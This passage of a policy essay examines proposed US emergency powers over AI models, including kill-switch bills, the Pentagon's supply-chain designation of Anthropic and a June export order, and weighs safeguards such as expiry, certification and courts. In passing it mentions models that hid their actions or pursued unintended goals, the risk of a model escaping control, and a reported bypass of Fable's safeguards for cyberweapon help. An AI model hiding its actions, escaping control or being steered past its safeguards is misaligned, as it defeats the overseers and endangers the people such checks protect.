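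The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would clearly stop training runs. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made safety rules. The department could also order dangerous systems disconnected, modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The pause has no fixed end date, so an administration could prolong it by hiring slowly.

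None of these bills has become law. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat supported a bill, overcoming a filibuster would take four Republican senators, and overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

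Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, sees some signs that kill switches could win such a supermajority. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring also finds support in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

Opponents of such powers can cite the American government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026. The company had a $200 million contract with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), which insisted on being able to use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

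On 27 February President Trump and the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that on 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, finding that no milder measure was reasonably available and that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action. The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work.

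The department said it feared Anthropic might change Claude so that it would not perform tasks the military considered necessary and covered by the contract. Anthropic said the government was punishing it for its views, violating its right to free speech. It also accused officials of misusing a security law to avoid the normal process for cancelling a contract.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results on them. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation made under the law that applies only to sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes Judge Rita Lin's finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. She saw no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage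 its model.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The law behind it covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but said the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law treated a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its own restrictions as this kind of risk.

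The department has a reasonable case as a customer. A military may want software that will not refuse a task in the middle of an operation, and other federal agencies can still buy from Anthropic. But a customer can normally stop buying a product without restricting what its contractors use in its work, as this designation does. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials could now use a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against any American company whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. The ruling also matters for if-then commitments, because developers often keep them by training models to refuse dangerous requests, and the department can now treat some safeguards as a security risk.

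The two sides also disagree about the June export order. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown officials how to get round Fable's safeguards and make it help with a cyberweapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, so the government acted as a last resort. Anthropic said the method was narrow and revealed only minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company.

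Ten days earlier, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticizes officials for then using the fastest and least accountable tool they had. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the order hurt people using the models to defend computer systems and angered Europeans, who lost access without warning.

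### Does the power invite its use?

Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their programme because of the risk of abuse. They grant that the usual catastrophes, such as a model escaping control or terrorists designing a pathogen, call for quick and decisive executive action. But they also think a government could use control over advanced AI to entrench itself, remove democratic checks and punish its enemies. The power to make a company change a dangerous model would also let a president make it remove a restriction he dislikes. Winter and Bullock see the Anthropic dispute as an example of this problem, because the same orders might be right in a real emergency.

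Such a power is tempting to use for several reasons. Legislators cannot foresee every danger, so they tend to define emergencies vaguely, and the official who decides whether one exists may benefit from declaring it. A company that depends on government contracts and licences may give in when an official only threatens to use the power. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer, an advocate of permissionless innovation, said officials were "far more likely" to misuse the bill than to stop an intrusion with it. He also expects companies to do what the law requires and then stop competing on safety.

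In the United States, the elected oversight that Winter and Bullock rely on would come partly from the White House. But the president announced Anthropic's removal from the supply chain, so White House oversight would not have protected the company. Winter and Bullock also suggest banning officials from using AI systems that will carry out illegal orders. Such a ban might stop a government from turning AI on its citizens, but it would not prevent an unfair order to shut down a company's model.

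Leaving out new powers did not prevent abuse either, because the government used export controls and procurement laws instead. A narrower law could therefore reduce the danger, provided Congress also barred officials from using the older, vaguer laws to get around its limits.

In the worked example, raising the chance of an effective response from 80% to 90% would produce no net gain if either false alarms rose by about 11 percentage points or the chance of a timely warning fell from 80% to 71%. The chance of a timely warning could fall that far if companies told officials less for fear of how they would use the information. These figures leave out the political damage from a government that can switch off its critics' technology.

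### Which safeguards would hold?

Automatic expiry does little to limit emergency powers if the person who holds them can also extend them, as the National Emergencies Act of 1976 shows. Congress passed the Act to prevent emergencies from continuing indefinitely. A presidential emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider ending it every six months. Yet the emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 has lasted more than 45 years because successive presidents have renewed it. In 2025, more than 40 emergencies were in force.

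An expiry date works better when only the legislature can extend the power. In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to build a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell short of the required two-thirds. If the emergency had needed congressional approval to continue, a majority in either house could have ended it. Legislators can still extend powers out of habit. Sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made fourteen of them permanent in early 2006.

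An independent body could certify that the trigger has been met. No such body certifies national emergencies, which the 1976 Act does not define. Trump said of his border emergency, "I didn't need to do this", so a certifier would have found it hard to conclude that the emergency was necessary. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary would consult two other officials, but all three serve the president. The EU has a panel of independent scientists who can alert the Commission to a risk, though the Commission can act without them.

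Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that, two days before the June order, Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. He also wanted the government to be able to block models found too dangerous in those tests, with safeguards against political favouritism. America has few suitable certifiers. Officials from the federal testing centre are moving to the White House, and METR works at the companies' invitation.

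Certification also takes time. An outside team might confirm within a day that an agent had broken into a hospital's computers, but it would need longer to show that a model would help a novice make a pathogen. Congress could, for example, let the secretary act alone for 72 hours and require certification after that. In June a certifier might have repeated the disputed attack on Fable's safeguards over the weekend and reported how serious it was.

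Courts can also act quickly. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills 55 days after he ordered it. But its ruling on IEEPA tariffs came about a year after Trump began imposing them, and the California ruling came 177 days after Hegseth's designation, when the 180 days for removing Anthropic's products had almost run out. A developer that waited that long for a court to lift a wrongful halt could fall far behind its rivals. A law could require a first ruling within two or three weeks. Judges usually defer to the president, though, on whether an emergency exists at all.

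A short list of permitted orders would leave less for a court to decide. Under the National Emergencies Act, a declaration gives the president access to well over 100 powers in other laws, including many that have little to do with the crisis. The AI Kill Switch Act is better here because it lists specific measures and requires officials to match them to the danger, but its triggers are much broader. Models from several companies have already hidden their actions or pursued unintended goals, so a secretary might find a covered incident at almost any frontier developer and choose which one to punish. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring officials to treat comparable models alike, which in June would have forced the government to explain why it had restricted only Anthropic's models.

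In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) complain that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off or when its use would be justified. Wiblin thinks people should draft good legislation now, while they have time to think. He expects that after a severe incident, voters and politicians may come to see interference with AI companies as desirable in itself. Legislators who hold that view are unlikely to spend much time on expiry clauses.
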